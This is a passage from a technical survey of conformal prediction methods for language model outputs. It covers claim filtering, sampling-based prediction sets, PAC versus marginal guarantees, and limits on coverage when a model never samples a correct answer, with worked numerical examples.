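Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "in Kentucky" stands for the set of all statements that imply it, including the reference. An answer's set covers the reference exactly when the reference implies the answer, which is also what makes the answer correct. Removing a detail makes the answer vaguer and its set larger. An empty answer makes no claims, so every statement implies it and its set contains all statements.

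Their method, which they call conformal factuality, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function rates each claim. The most successful one samples five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. The software drops claims that score below a cut-off.
4. A language model merges the remaining claims into readable text.

Raising this cut-off removes more claims and so enlarges the set, which is the opposite of what happens with a threshold on whole outputs.

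For calibration, people label each claim in the calibration answers as supported or not. Every answer then has a lowest safe cut-off, just above its highest-scoring false claim. Split conformal prediction picks a cut-off that is safe for enough of these answers, which gives a marginal guarantee:

P( every remaining claim is supported ) ≥ 1 − ε

The sets are nested as long as the merging step doesn't add or drop claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also cover rewriting methods that produce sets that aren't nested, by counting a cut-off as safe for an answer only if all higher cut-offs are safe too.

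They labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three collections. On short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from between 25 and 30 percent to about 80 percent. On questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, from around 75 percent. On mathematics problems, where the claims are steps in a solution, removing about a tenth of them produced a similar gain. They also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is supported, but it let them keep few additional claims.

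Across random splits into halves of 25, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of this comes from the small test halves, and part from variation between calibration sets, which a marginal guarantee permits. A PAC version only needs to change how many of the labelled answers may still contain a false claim at the chosen cut-off. With 50 labelled answers and ε = 0.2, the marginal rule allows nine. The counting rule with δ = 0.05 would allow five, so it would remove more claims.

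Later work on claim filtering has mostly kept the marginal guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps it, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) adds a version that holds within each of several groups of inputs. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) aims for 90 and 95 percent in a system that looks up documents before it answers, and uses 60 questions for calibration and testing together. A PAC guarantee of 95 percent with δ = 0.05 requires at least 59 calibration questions with no misses, so 60 questions could not provide one and leave enough for a proper test.

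Quach and colleagues do give a PAC guarantee for parts of a text. Their method draws several outputs from the model, splits them into sentences or similar components, and keeps those with a confidence score of at least γ. If K(X) is the collection of components kept for input X, the guarantee is

P_D( P( every component in K(X) is acceptable | D ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A generated X-ray report might contain the sentences "The heart is mildly enlarged" and "The lungs are clear". The method could keep the first and drop the second. Because it gathers components from several reports, it can also keep a finding that appears in only one of them. The developer considers only the values of γ that Learn Then Test certifies and picks the one that keeps the most components on average.

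Calibration uses the maximum of 20 outputs per input. In use, the system may stop sampling earlier, which leaves fewer components to choose from and so cannot add a false one. The developer can therefore calibrate γ separately from the stopping rule. If each guarantee has failure probability δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

In their tests on X-ray reports and news summaries, a component counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with some sentence in a human reference. This standard is weaker than the support Mohri and Hashimoto checked by hand, so "every component is acceptable" is a weaker claim here than it sounds.

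Xu and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume that the components are nearly independent, which fails for code. The guarantees do not need this assumption, because calibration counts whole outputs, so an answer with one false claim and an answer with five are both one miss. The objection has more force when it comes to usefulness, because a program usually doesn't run with a line missing, while a paragraph often still makes sense without one of its sentences. Partial programs deal with this by marking the gap. Filtered text leaves it unmarked, so a reader of a filtered biography cannot see that the model also named a birthplace and that the software removed it.

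### What an open answer is worth

The template `??` contains every program, and an empty text contains no false claims. Both always count as correct, so a developer can reach any coverage target however poor the model is, given enough calibration data to certify that target with zero misses. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their outputs may be uninformative or even empty. Coverage for these sets has to be read alongside a measure of how much of the answer remains.

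The average share of content removed doesn't show how removals are spread across outputs. If templates lose 45 percent of their nodes on average, every program could be about half open, which gives every user a rough draft. It is also possible that 55 percent of programs are intact and the rest are blank, in which case the system either answers or abstains. Mohri and Hashimoto checked this for their biographies at the 80 percent target and found that most lost about half of their claims, so the filter was not just blanking the difficult ones.

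Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined claim filtering on biographies, mathematics and search questions in systems that give the model reference documents. They found that filtered answers were often of little use at high targets because so many were empty or nearly empty. They propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the share of non-empty answers that are fully correct.

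Empty answers count as correct, so a filter can meet its target even when many of its non-empty answers contain errors. Suppose a filter with a 90 percent target leaves 600 of 1,000 answers empty, and 100 of the other 400 contain a false claim. The filter meets its target because 900 answers contain nothing false, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error. As with abstention, a developer can instead control the error rate among non-empty answers by counting errors only among those and testing the cut-offs with a method like Learn Then Test.

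Even a correct and fairly long text may fail to answer the question. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the filter removes the date, the user may be left with several true sentences about the bridge. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining text has enough correct information to recover the answer. They calculate this separately for answers that had enough before filtering, because filtering only removes claims and cannot add information that was missing.

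A better score keeps more of the text at the same target, and the score is the part of the system that developers can most easily replace. Scoring claims with a larger language model did not reliably help. Within one family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Small models trained to judge whether a document supports a statement matched or beat general language models as scorers, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

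The share of nodes removed is a crude measure of a partial program's usefulness, because a template may keep 90 percent of a program and leave open the one expression that made the task difficult. Xu and colleagues suggest that partial programs could reduce the work of reviewing generated code. When a template covers a correct program, all the code it keeps belongs to that program, so a reviewer could concentrate on the holes. With ε = 0.1, however, up to one template in ten keeps something wrong, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the template. Khakhar, Zhang, Xu and their colleagues did not test the templates on programmers, so there is little evidence on whether a programmer finishes faster with a certified template than with the model's complete first attempt, which was right 70 percent of the time in the SQL experiment. Khakhar and colleagues say that user studies would be needed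 to compare ways of presenting these sets.

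## Sets built by sampling answers

A prediction set can also be a short list of complete answers that the user can read or run as they are. Software builds the list by sampling answers from the model until a stopping rule tells it to stop. Quach and colleagues calibrate this rule in a method they call conformal language modeling.

### How many draws are enough

Suppose every draw has the same probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that k draws all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the set misses with probability at most ε if

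k ≥ ln(ε) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 4.3, so five draws are enough to reach 95 percent coverage. Four draws give 93.8 percent, and five give 96.9 percent. Quach and colleagues use this as a toy case because in practice nobody knows p.

Knowing the average of p would not be enough either. Suppose p is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half, so the average is still 0.5. Five draws then almost always succeed on the easy questions but only 41 percent of the time on the hard ones, for overall coverage of about 70 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 22 draws per question, most of which are unnecessary for the easy questions. Software that could distinguish the two kinds could also reach 95 percent by drawing twice for each easy question and 23 times for each hard one, an average of 12.5 draws per question.

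A good stopping rule should therefore get its threshold from calibration data instead of an assumed p, and stop early on easy questions.

### The sampling procedure

The developer supplies three scoring functions. Q(x, y) rates the quality of one answer, S(y, y′) measures how similar two answers are, and F(C) is the confidence that the set C already contains an acceptable answer. Each function has its own threshold. The procedure then runs as follows:

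1. Start with an empty set C.
2. Draw an answer y from the model.
3. If Q(x, y) is below λ₂, discard y as poor and go to step 6.
4. If the similarity between y and any member of C is above λ₁, discard y as redundant and go to step 6.
5. Add y to C. If F(C) is at least λ₃, stop and return C.
6. If the number of draws has reached the maximum, stop and return C. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Quach and colleagues measure quality by the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length:

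Q(x, y) = p(y | x)^(1/L), where L = ((5 + number of tokens) / 6)^0.6

L is 1 for a one-token answer and 3.7 for a text of 49 tokens. Without this adjustment, a long report would score badly just because its probability is a product of many factors. The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

The thresholds affect one another. Raising λ₂ discards more poor answers, but it may also discard the only acceptable one. If F adds up the quality of the accepted answers, however, discarding some of them also delays the stop, and the extra draws may produce an acceptable answer that the set would otherwise lack. The similarity check can also discard an acceptable answer, since an acceptable X-ray report may differ from an unacceptable one by only the word "no". Because tightening a threshold can raise or lower the miss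 rate, Quach and colleagues calibrate all three together with Learn Then Test.

From the settings that pass, they choose the one with the lowest average of

0.5 · (answers in the set) + 0.5 · (excess draws / all draws)

Excess draws are those made after the first acceptable answer. If the software draws eight answers and the third is the first acceptable one, the excess fraction is 5/8. Equal weights favor keeping sets small over limiting draws, because with 20 draws the set-size term can reach 10 while the excess-draw term is always below 0.5.

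The developer can draw 20 answers to each calibration question once, check them all, and replay the procedure with different thresholds, without drawing new answers for each one.

### Two X-ray images

In one demonstration, Quach and colleagues set ε = 0.7 for a model that writes X-ray reports, and F was the sum of the quality scores. Calibration gave a stopping threshold λ₃ of 282 millionths. The table lists the scores for two images, also in millionths.

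| Draw | First image: score | First image: total | Second image: score | Second image: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 34.3 | 0.07 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 5,360 | 5,394 | 0.24 | 19.9 |
| 4 | | | 235 | 255 |
| 5 | | | 469 | 724 |

For the first image, the third report took the total past the threshold. The set was a success because that report was acceptable, although the first two were not. For the second image, sampling stopped after five reports, none of them acceptable. The guarantee allows such misses on up to 70 percent of images, which is far too many for a hospital.

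Scores for single answers can mislead. In a news example about hormone therapy, a summary with a quality score of 0.91 failed the correctness check and one with a score of 0.51 passed. In another, about ship debris found off Oregon, the software drew 19 summaries, discarded 11 as redundant and kept eight, of which only the last passed. (At the printed stopping threshold of 1.02, sampling should have ended at the seventh draw, when the total was 1.07. The printed value is probably not the one that produced this example.)

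### Results on three tasks

The main experiments covered three tasks, with δ = 0.05 and at most 20 draws per input:

| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small, trained on about 176,000 images | An automatic labeller gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L similarity to a human summary is at least 0.35 |
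| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | LLaMA-13B, shown 32 example questions with answers | It matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

Quach and colleagues ran 100 trials per task. Each trial used 10 percent of the data to put the settings in order, 20 percent to test them, and 70 percent to measure the results. They compared four choices of F:

| Stopping score | Value of F | Miss rate | Set size | Excess draws |
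| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-K | Number of draws, with nothing discarded | Within the target | More than twice that of Max or Sum on TriviaQA, competitive on longer texts | Many more than Max |
| First-K with rejection | Number of draws, with redundant answers discarded | Just below the target | Similar to Max and Sum | More than Max |
| Max | Highest quality score in the set | Just below the target | Less than half that of First-K on TriviaQA | Fewest overall |
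| Sum | Total of the quality scores | Just below the target | Less than half that of First-K on TriviaQA | Many more than Max |

First-K draws the same number of answers for every question, so it cannot use fewer draws on easy ones. Max can stop as soon as one high-quality answer appears, which explains its low excess. Discarding duplicates was enough to make the sets small, but it did not reduce the number of draws.

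The miss rates are averages over the 100 trials, so they are weak evidence for the outer level of the guarantee. The average can be below ε even if many individual trials are above it. A direct test would compare δ with the share of trials whose miss rate exceeded ε.

The method also needs many correctness checks. On TriviaQA, each trial used about 4,400 calibration questions with 20 answers each, or about 88,000 checks. This is practical if each check compares two short strings, but it is too many for a radiologist to do by hand.

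Park and Kim (2023), in *PAC Neural Prediction Set Learning to Quantify the Uncertainty of Generative Language Models*, kept the PAC guarantee but replaced the single threshold of earlier prediction sets with a neural network. They report that, on average across four datasets and six models, their sets quantify uncertainty 63 percent more precisely than a standard baseline. Most later sampling methods do not provide the outer level of the guarantee.

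### Predicting the number of draws

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, return to the formula from the toy case. Their method, Generative Prediction Sets, uses only the question to set how many answers to draw, before the model has written any. Let K be the number of draws needed to get the first acceptable answer. A set of k draws contains an acceptable answer exactly when K is at most k, so the task reduces to finding an upper limit on K.

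1. On separate training questions, the developer draws many answers, records what share of them is acceptable, and trains a small model to predict this share from the question.
2. For each calibration question, the toy formula turns the predicted share into a number of draws. The developer also records the true K. If none of 25 draws is acceptable, K counts as 26.
3. The developer finds the smallest number of extra draws, c, that would have been enough on nearly all calibration questions. With 100 questions and ε = 0.1, the marginal rule requires 91 of them.
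4. For a new question, the software adds c to the number from the formula and draws that many answers. If the total is above 25, it abstains.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and c = 2. If the predicted share is 0.5, the formula gives four draws and the software makes six. If it is 0.1, the formula gives 22 and the software makes 24. If it is 0.05, the formula gives 45, so the software abstains. Poor predictions make c larger and lead to more draws or more abstention, but they do not affect the guarantee.

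One version of the predictor, GPS-L, is a linear regression on the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt. The other, GPS-HS, is a neural network that takes the language model's internal activations for the prompt as input. OpenAI does not publish these activations for GPT-4o mini, so Shahrokhi and colleagues took them from Phi-2, a small open model run on the same prompts.

Fixing the number of answers in advance lets a computer generate them all in one batch, which is faster than drawing them one by one. Calibration also needs fewer checks, since K is known once one answer has passed. The disadvantage is that the software cannot adjust the number based on what it draws, so it makes all the planned draws even if the first answer is clearly good.

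#### Results on data-science problems

DS-1000 is a collection of data-science programming problems. With GPT-4o mini, the method of Quach and colleagues found no valid setting for any ε from 0.1 to 0.5, so it abstained on everything. GPS-HS abstained only on some problems:

| ε | Problems with no answer | Coverage, with abstentions counted as successes | Share of returned sets with a working program | Draws per set | Distinct programs per set |
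| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 84% | 96% | about 75% | 24.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 78% | about 61% | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 59% | about 51% | 15.9 | 3.4 |

(The fourth column follows from the two before it. The last two assume that the column headings in Shahrokhi and colleagues' table are swapped, since a set without duplicates cannot have more members than there were draws.)

Abstentions count as successes, as empty answers do in claim filtering, so the method can meet a 90 percent target even though about a quarter of the sets it returns contain no working program. The fourth column is the relevant one for a programmer, who sees only the returned sets. Its values still rise as ε falls, which means that the predictor identifies some of the hard problems.

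The other four datasets were two collections of mathematics problems, a collection of short Python tasks called MBPP, and TriviaQA. With GPT-4o mini, the sets were about as large as those of Quach and colleagues once ε reached 0.3 and the methods rarely abstained. At stricter targets, Quach and colleagues' sets were smaller, but their method abstained so often that few questions received a useful set. GPS-HS did worse on MBPP, probably because its predictor had only 150 training examples there.

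### Calibrating filters one at a time

*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) reduces the number of correctness checks in another way. Its method, SCOPE-Gen, draws an initial set of answers and then prunes it with a series of filters. The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the initial set does and at least one such answer survives every filter. Coverage is therefore a product with one factor per stage, and the developer can calibrate each factor separately. With three stages and a 90 percent target, the developer could calibrate each stage to 96.6 percent, since 0.966³ is about 0.90.

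SCOPE-Gen gives a marginal guarantee. Kladny and colleagues report that it needs far fewer correctness checks during calibration than earlier methods, which matters most when an expert has to do each check. They tested it on generating text and completing partial molecules.

Calibrating each stage separately uses data less efficiently than calibrating a single threshold. Suppose a developer has 300 questions and gives 100 to each of three stages. The marginal rule allows two misses per stage, for average coverage of about 91.3 percent. A single threshold calibrated on all 300 questions could miss 29 of them, for average coverage of 90.0 percent. The extra coverage from separate calibration requires more draws or larger sets.

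*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both SCOPE-Gen and Quach and colleagues' conformal language modeling for this loss. The criticism applies to SCOPE-Gen but not to conformal language modeling, which calibrates its three thresholds jointly with a single δ. Quach and colleagues do split their data, but only to find a good order for testing the settings.

### One threshold for many kinds of output

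Conf-Gen itself has a single adjustable number, λ. The developer chooses a rule that turns the generated outputs into a final result and becomes more cautious as λ rises, along with a way to score how acceptable the result is. Calibration picks the smallest λ for which the average score on the n calibration inputs is at least

(1 − ε) · (n + 1) / n

This rule guarantees an expected score of at least 1 − ε on a new input. If every score is 1 or 0, it is the same as the marginal rule.

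For question answering, the rule is to draw answers until one has a quality score above λ and then remove exact duplicates. Other tasks use other rules, and the result need not be a set.

#### Web agents

WebVoyager is a collection of web-browsing tasks for AI agents, such as finding a paper or a hotel room. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues removed tasks that logins, advertisements or bot protection made impossible, and used 80 percent of the remaining 542 for calibration. GPT-4.1 attempted each task up to ten times and estimated after every step how much of the task it had completed. The software returned all attempts up to the first whose final estimate was above λ. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the attempts succeeded.

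A single attempt succeeded nearly 60 percent of the time. Conf-Gen could guarantee a success rate above 65 percent with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80 percent with more attempts. A set of attempts is useful only if failed attempts do no harm. Booking the wrong hotel, for example, is expensive even if the next attempt books the right one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which one to carry out.

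#### Memorized images

The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 has memorized some of its training images and reproduces them almost exactly when given certain prompts. For each of 52 such images, the researchers had a language model change the prompt one token at a time, starting with the tokens most responsible for the copying. Conf-Gen then returned only the first image in the resulting series whose memorization score was low enough. Ten people judged whether each image was a copy, a good variation, or unrelated to the original. Conf-Gen guarantees that, on average, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the judges would say the returned image is not a copy.

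In the experiment, the judges considered a large share of the returned images good variations. The method therefore did not avoid copies just by always returning the most heavily altered image, which would often be unrelated to the original.

The usual theory does not quite fit this task, because changing more of a prompt can occasionally produce a closer copy. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that the guarantee needs only a weaker condition, roughly that more caution helps on average. They consider this condition plausible for the images but do not prove that it holds. Learn Then Test would need no such condition, but it would need more than the 26 calibration images they had.

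In a third task, Conf-Gen decides when a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions to answer an ambiguous request. The data were 316 conversations, half of them used for calibration.

### Comparing set sizes fairly

| Method | What calibration chooses | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal language modeling | Three thresholds, jointly | PAC |
| PAC neural prediction sets | A prediction set defined by a neural network | PAC |
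| SCOPE-Gen | One threshold per stage | Marginal |
| Generative Prediction Sets | The number of extra draws | Marginal |
| Conf-Gen | One threshold | Marginal |

A marginal guarantee is weaker than a PAC guarantee at the same ε, so a marginal method may produce smaller sets for that reason alone. Shahrokhi and colleagues correct for this by using the Beta distribution to find a stricter nominal error at which their own method's coverage falls below 1 − ε for at most 5 percent of calibration sets. For DS-1000, with 200 calibration problems and ε = 0.1, they lowered the nominal error to 5.94 percent, which allows 10 misses where the counting rule would allow 12. The comparison is therefore slightly unfavorable to their method, and the version they tested in effect has a PAC guarantee.

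Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compare Conf-Gen with Quach and colleagues' method on TriviaQA at equal nominal coverage, from 62 to 86 percent. They describe no adjustment for δ. Conf-Gen returned shorter lists for targets up to 84 percent. From 85 percent upward, no finite threshold was good enough, so Conf-Gen drew all 20 answers every time, and Quach and colleagues' method returned shorter lists.

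Conf-Gen's weaker guarantee probably explains a small part of its advantage at moderate targets and more of it near 84 percent, where each further point of coverage takes many draws. In Quach and colleagues' own experiment, the final tests on TriviaQA used about 2,900 questions. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a setting may miss about 550 of these, or 18.7 percent, so the PAC method's coverage has to be about 1.3 percentage points above the target. A fair test would lower Conf-Gen's nominal error, as Shahrokhi and colleagues did for their method.

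### The price of the outer level

The questions with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 can also show how many extra draws the PAC guarantee requires. If the software makes the same number of draws for every question, reaching a 90 percent target takes 16 draws. With 100 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, a PAC rule sets the target at about 95 percent, which takes 22 draws. With 2,000 calibration questions, it sets the target at about 91 percent, which takes 17. The outer level therefore requires far fewer extra draws when calibration data are plentiful.

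The web-agent task has about 430 calibration tasks and a 65 percent coverage target. Under the marginal rule, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, and about one developer in twenty would get less than 61 percent. Under a PAC rule, a developer would have to aim for about 69 percent to keep the risk of coverage below 65 percent at one in twenty.

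The main benefit of the marginal guarantee is that it works with very little data. Nine calibration inputs are enough for a 90 percent target, while a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs at least 29. The memorization experiment had 26 calibration images, too few for a PAC guarantee at that level.

A developer with more data can often restore the outer level without changing the method. In Generative Prediction Sets, drawing more samples can only add answers, so the sets are nested and the counting rule applies. With 100 independent calibration questions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developer chooses c so that the draws would have been enough on 96 questions instead of 91. Conf-Gen's question-answering rule allows the same change, because a higher λ can only lengthen the list.

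## When the model never produces a correct answer

Lowering the threshold keeps more of the sampled answers, but it can't add an acceptable answer if the model never produced one. A sampling failure occurs when none of the sampled answers to a question is acceptable, and the question is then a miss at every threshold. If the probability of a sampling failure exceeds ε, no threshold can meet the target.

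### Why more draws stop helping

With M independent draws per question, the sampling-failure rate is the average over all questions of (1 − p)^M, the formula from the earlier toy case, where p is the chance that one draw is acceptable:

f(M) = E[ (1 − p)^M ]

As M grows, f(M) falls toward the share of questions with p = 0. If that share is 10 percent, no number of draws can reach 95 percent coverage. Suppose that 70 percent of questions have p = 0.8, 20 percent have p = 0.1 and 10 percent have p = 0:

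| Draws per question | Sampling failures |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.8% |
| 20 | 12.4% |
| 50 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 10.0% |

In theory, a language model gives every text some positive probability, but a probability of one in a billion is effectively zero here. The sampling software can also make some probabilities exactly zero. With a "top-p" setting of 0.9, for example, it samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability at each step. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) lists three changes that can lower the floor on miscoverage: drawing more samples, decoding differently, and grouping answers differently.

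Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, measured sampling failures on TriviaQA for two sizes of the open model LLaMA 3.1, using a second model to check whether an answer agreed in meaning with the reference:

| Draws | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 4.5% |

The larger model failed less often with five draws than the smaller one did with 20. The failure rate also varies with the correctness check. When Hu and colleagues used a similarity score instead, the smaller model's failure rate at 20 draws ranged from 0.4 to 7.6 percent, depending on how similar an answer had to be to count as correct.

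### A two-part error budget

A prediction set can miss because sampling failed, or because a filter discarded every acceptable sample. If f is the sampling-failure rate and d is the discard rate among questions where sampling succeeded, then

miscoverage = f + (1 − f) · d

Suppose a developer draws 20 answers to each of 500 calibration questions and finds no acceptable answer for 30 of them. The observed failure rate is 6 percent, and with δ = 0.05 the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate is about 8 percent. The developer therefore can't guarantee a 5 percent target. A 10 percent target leaves about two percentage points for errors made by the filter.

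The 8 percent bound already uses the full δ of 0.05. If the developer computes a second bound for the filter at the same δ, the chance that at least one of the two is wrong can be as high as 10 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the developer could use δ = 0.025 for each bound. The bound on sampling failure then rises to about 8.5 percent, which leaves 1.5 percentage points for the filter, or a discard rate of 1.7 percent among successful questions. With 470 such questions, the counting rule allows only two discards.

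The developer can do much better by counting both kinds of miss together. For 500 questions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the counting rule allows 38 misses in total. Sampling failures account for 30, so the filter may discard all the acceptable answers on eight more questions. This method needs only one bound, so δ doesn't have to be split between the two stages. Separate bounds are looser because each adds its own safety margin, which together allow for bad luck in both stages at once. They are still useful for finding out which stage causes the misses.

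### SAFER

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) gives each stage its own error limit, ε₁ for sampling and ε₂ for filtering. It first chooses the number of draws. For each number up to a maximum, it counts the calibration questions without an acceptable answer and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, then picks the smallest number whose bound is at most ε₁.

Suppose the model fails on 52 of the 500 questions after five draws, 37 after ten and 30 after twenty. With ε₁ = 0.1 the limit is 38 failures, so the method chooses ten draws. With ε₁ = 0.05 the limit is 16, so even twenty draws are not enough and the method abstains from the whole task. Comparing several numbers of draws requires no correction for multiple testing, as with thresholds for nested sets, because more draws can never increase the number of failures.

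The second stage removes answers to which the model gave a low probability. It sets the cut-off using only calibration questions where sampling succeeded. Wang and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, total miscoverage is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂

The proof does not fully support this. The sampling stage has a PAC guarantee, but the filter uses a marginal rule, so the probability that its discard rate exceeds ε₂ can be much greater than δ.

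The experiments covered three question-answering datasets and five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA with ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, the five models' average miss rates were between 12.5 and 13.8 percent, below the combined limit of 14.5 percent. For LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the filter cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. An earlier method, TRON, assumes that sampling always succeeds eventually. With a 3 percent limit on sampling failures, its failure rate was more than 6 percent for one model.

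These averages give little information about δ. With ε₂ = 0.4, OpenChat-3.5 had an average miss rate of 42.3 percent against a limit of 43.0 percent, and the reported spread was 2.1 points. If that spread is a standard deviation across random splits of the data, the miss rate exceeded the limit in over a third of them, although noise in the test halves explains some of this. A developer who wants the full PAC guarantee can either apply the counting rule to the filter and divide δ between the stages, or count all the misses together.

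### Methods with a marginal guarantee

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* counts both kinds of miss together, but with a marginal rule. It estimates the lowest achievable ε as the number of sampling failures divided by n + 1, or 30/501 = 6.0 percent in the example. (The proof actually needs 31/501, or 6.2 percent, because the calibration rule adds one miss for the new question. Between these two values no threshold satisfies the rule.)

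This floor is an estimate of the failure rate, and the true rate could be 5 or 8 percent. With a 7 percent target, the marginal rule would allow four discards, while a PAC rule would abstain because the data can't rule out a sampling-failure rate of 8 percent. With a 10 percent target, the marginal rule allows 49 misses, which leaves 19 for the filter instead of eight.

The paper tests five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, with 20 draws per question. Average coverage generally met the target when ε was above the estimated floor and fell short when ε was below it.

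The paper also compares sets with single answers from beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the most likely complete one. The share of questions with at least one acceptable answer among the 20 samples was generally higher than the accuracy of the single answer, and the gap grew as the correctness check became stricter. So the models could often produce an acceptable answer when their first choice was wrong. However, the comparison gives sampling 20 attempts and beam search only one. The paper calls it fair because a user can always take the highest-scoring member of a set, but that user gets the accuracy of that one answer, not the coverage of the set.

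MiRD gives separate marginal bounds for the two stages. For sampling, it adds one failure to the count and divides by n + 1, which gives 6.2 percent in the example. Hu and colleagues describe this bound as substantially tighter than PAC bounds such as the 8 percent computed above, but it is smaller because its guarantee is weaker. If the true failure rate were 6 percent, about 47 percent of calibration sets of this size would give a marginal bound below that rate, compared with at most 5 percent for the Clopper–Pearson bound.

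Some earlier filtering methods drop the calibration questions on which sampling failed. The resulting guarantee is valid only for questions on which sampling succeeds, and a user can't tell which questions those are. MiRD keeps all the questions by scoring the reference answer even where the model never produced it. Its general proof has to assume that these scores behave like the scores of acceptable samples on new questions, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge doesn't follow from the data being exchangeable.

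In MiRD's experiments, an answer's score depends on how often it appears among the samples, so failed questions get the worst possible score. This makes the assumption unnecessary and the guarantee stronger than the one MiRD states. With 500 questions and a 10 percent limit, MiRD sets the cut-off so that 49 questions score worse than it. These include the 30 failures, so only 19 of the 470 successful questions lose their acceptable answers. The ordinary conformal argument then limits total miscoverage to at most 10 percent on average. MiRD's own bound is about 16 percent because it adds the sampling failures again.

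### The matchability ceiling

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows the effect of calibrating without accounting for the floor. For each of 2,104 questions from six datasets, a model wrote five clarified versions and answered each version ten times. Software then grouped the 50 answers by meaning. A question is "matchable" if one of its groups matches the reference answer, and coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions.

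The target was 90 percent coverage. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 81.1 percent on TriviaQA, 53.3 percent on PopQA and 36.7 percent on SimpleQA. In all three cases coverage equaled the matchable share, so calibration could not raise it further. In a check of 30 combinations of model and dataset, nearly 98 percent of the sets already contained every group of sampled answers.

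Azizi then compared Qwen3-8B with the 32-billion-parameter version, using new answers from both:

| Dataset | Matchable, 8 billion parameters | Matchable, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| AmbigQA | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenNQ | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| AmbigInst | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| SimpleQA | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| PopQA | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| All questions | 61.1% | 66.0% |

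Increasing the number of answers per question from five to 50 raised the matchable share by 3 to 14 percentage points where it had started below 90 percent, with most of the gain coming early. Passing difficult questions to a larger model helped very little on PopQA. With the 32-billion-parameter model as the fallback, at most 1.3 percent of the questions on which the system would otherwise have abstained got a covered answer.

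The largest model in these tests had 35 billion parameters, so the figures are probably a poor guide to the leading commercial models, which would likely find more of the answers. Those models would still never find the answers to some harder questions.

A developer might try to predict from the wording of questions which ones the model can answer, and return sets only for those that seem answerable. Azizi proves that if a share ρ of the selected questions is unmatchable, marginal coverage among the selected questions lies between 1 − ε − ρ and 1 − ρ. The upper limit holds because no set can cover an unmatchable question. In the experiments, average coverage was 74 percent among selected questions and 65 percent overall. In a separate audit, a strict cut-off selected 19 percent of the questions, and 84 percent of those were matchable, so even this group could not reach 90 percent coverage.

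### Adding "everything else" to the set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, avoid the ceiling on coverage by adding an element called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model did not produce. A set that contains this element counts as correct even when the model produced no correct answer, so any coverage target can be met. Such a set is much less informative, so their method, CPQ, is designed to include the element as rarely as possible.

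The method decides where to include it by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that another draw would give an answer not seen so far. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of answers that appeared exactly once) / (number of draws)

Suppose 20 draws for the capital of Kazakhstan give "Astana" 11 times, "Almaty" six times and three other answers once each. The estimate is 3/20, or 15 percent. If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

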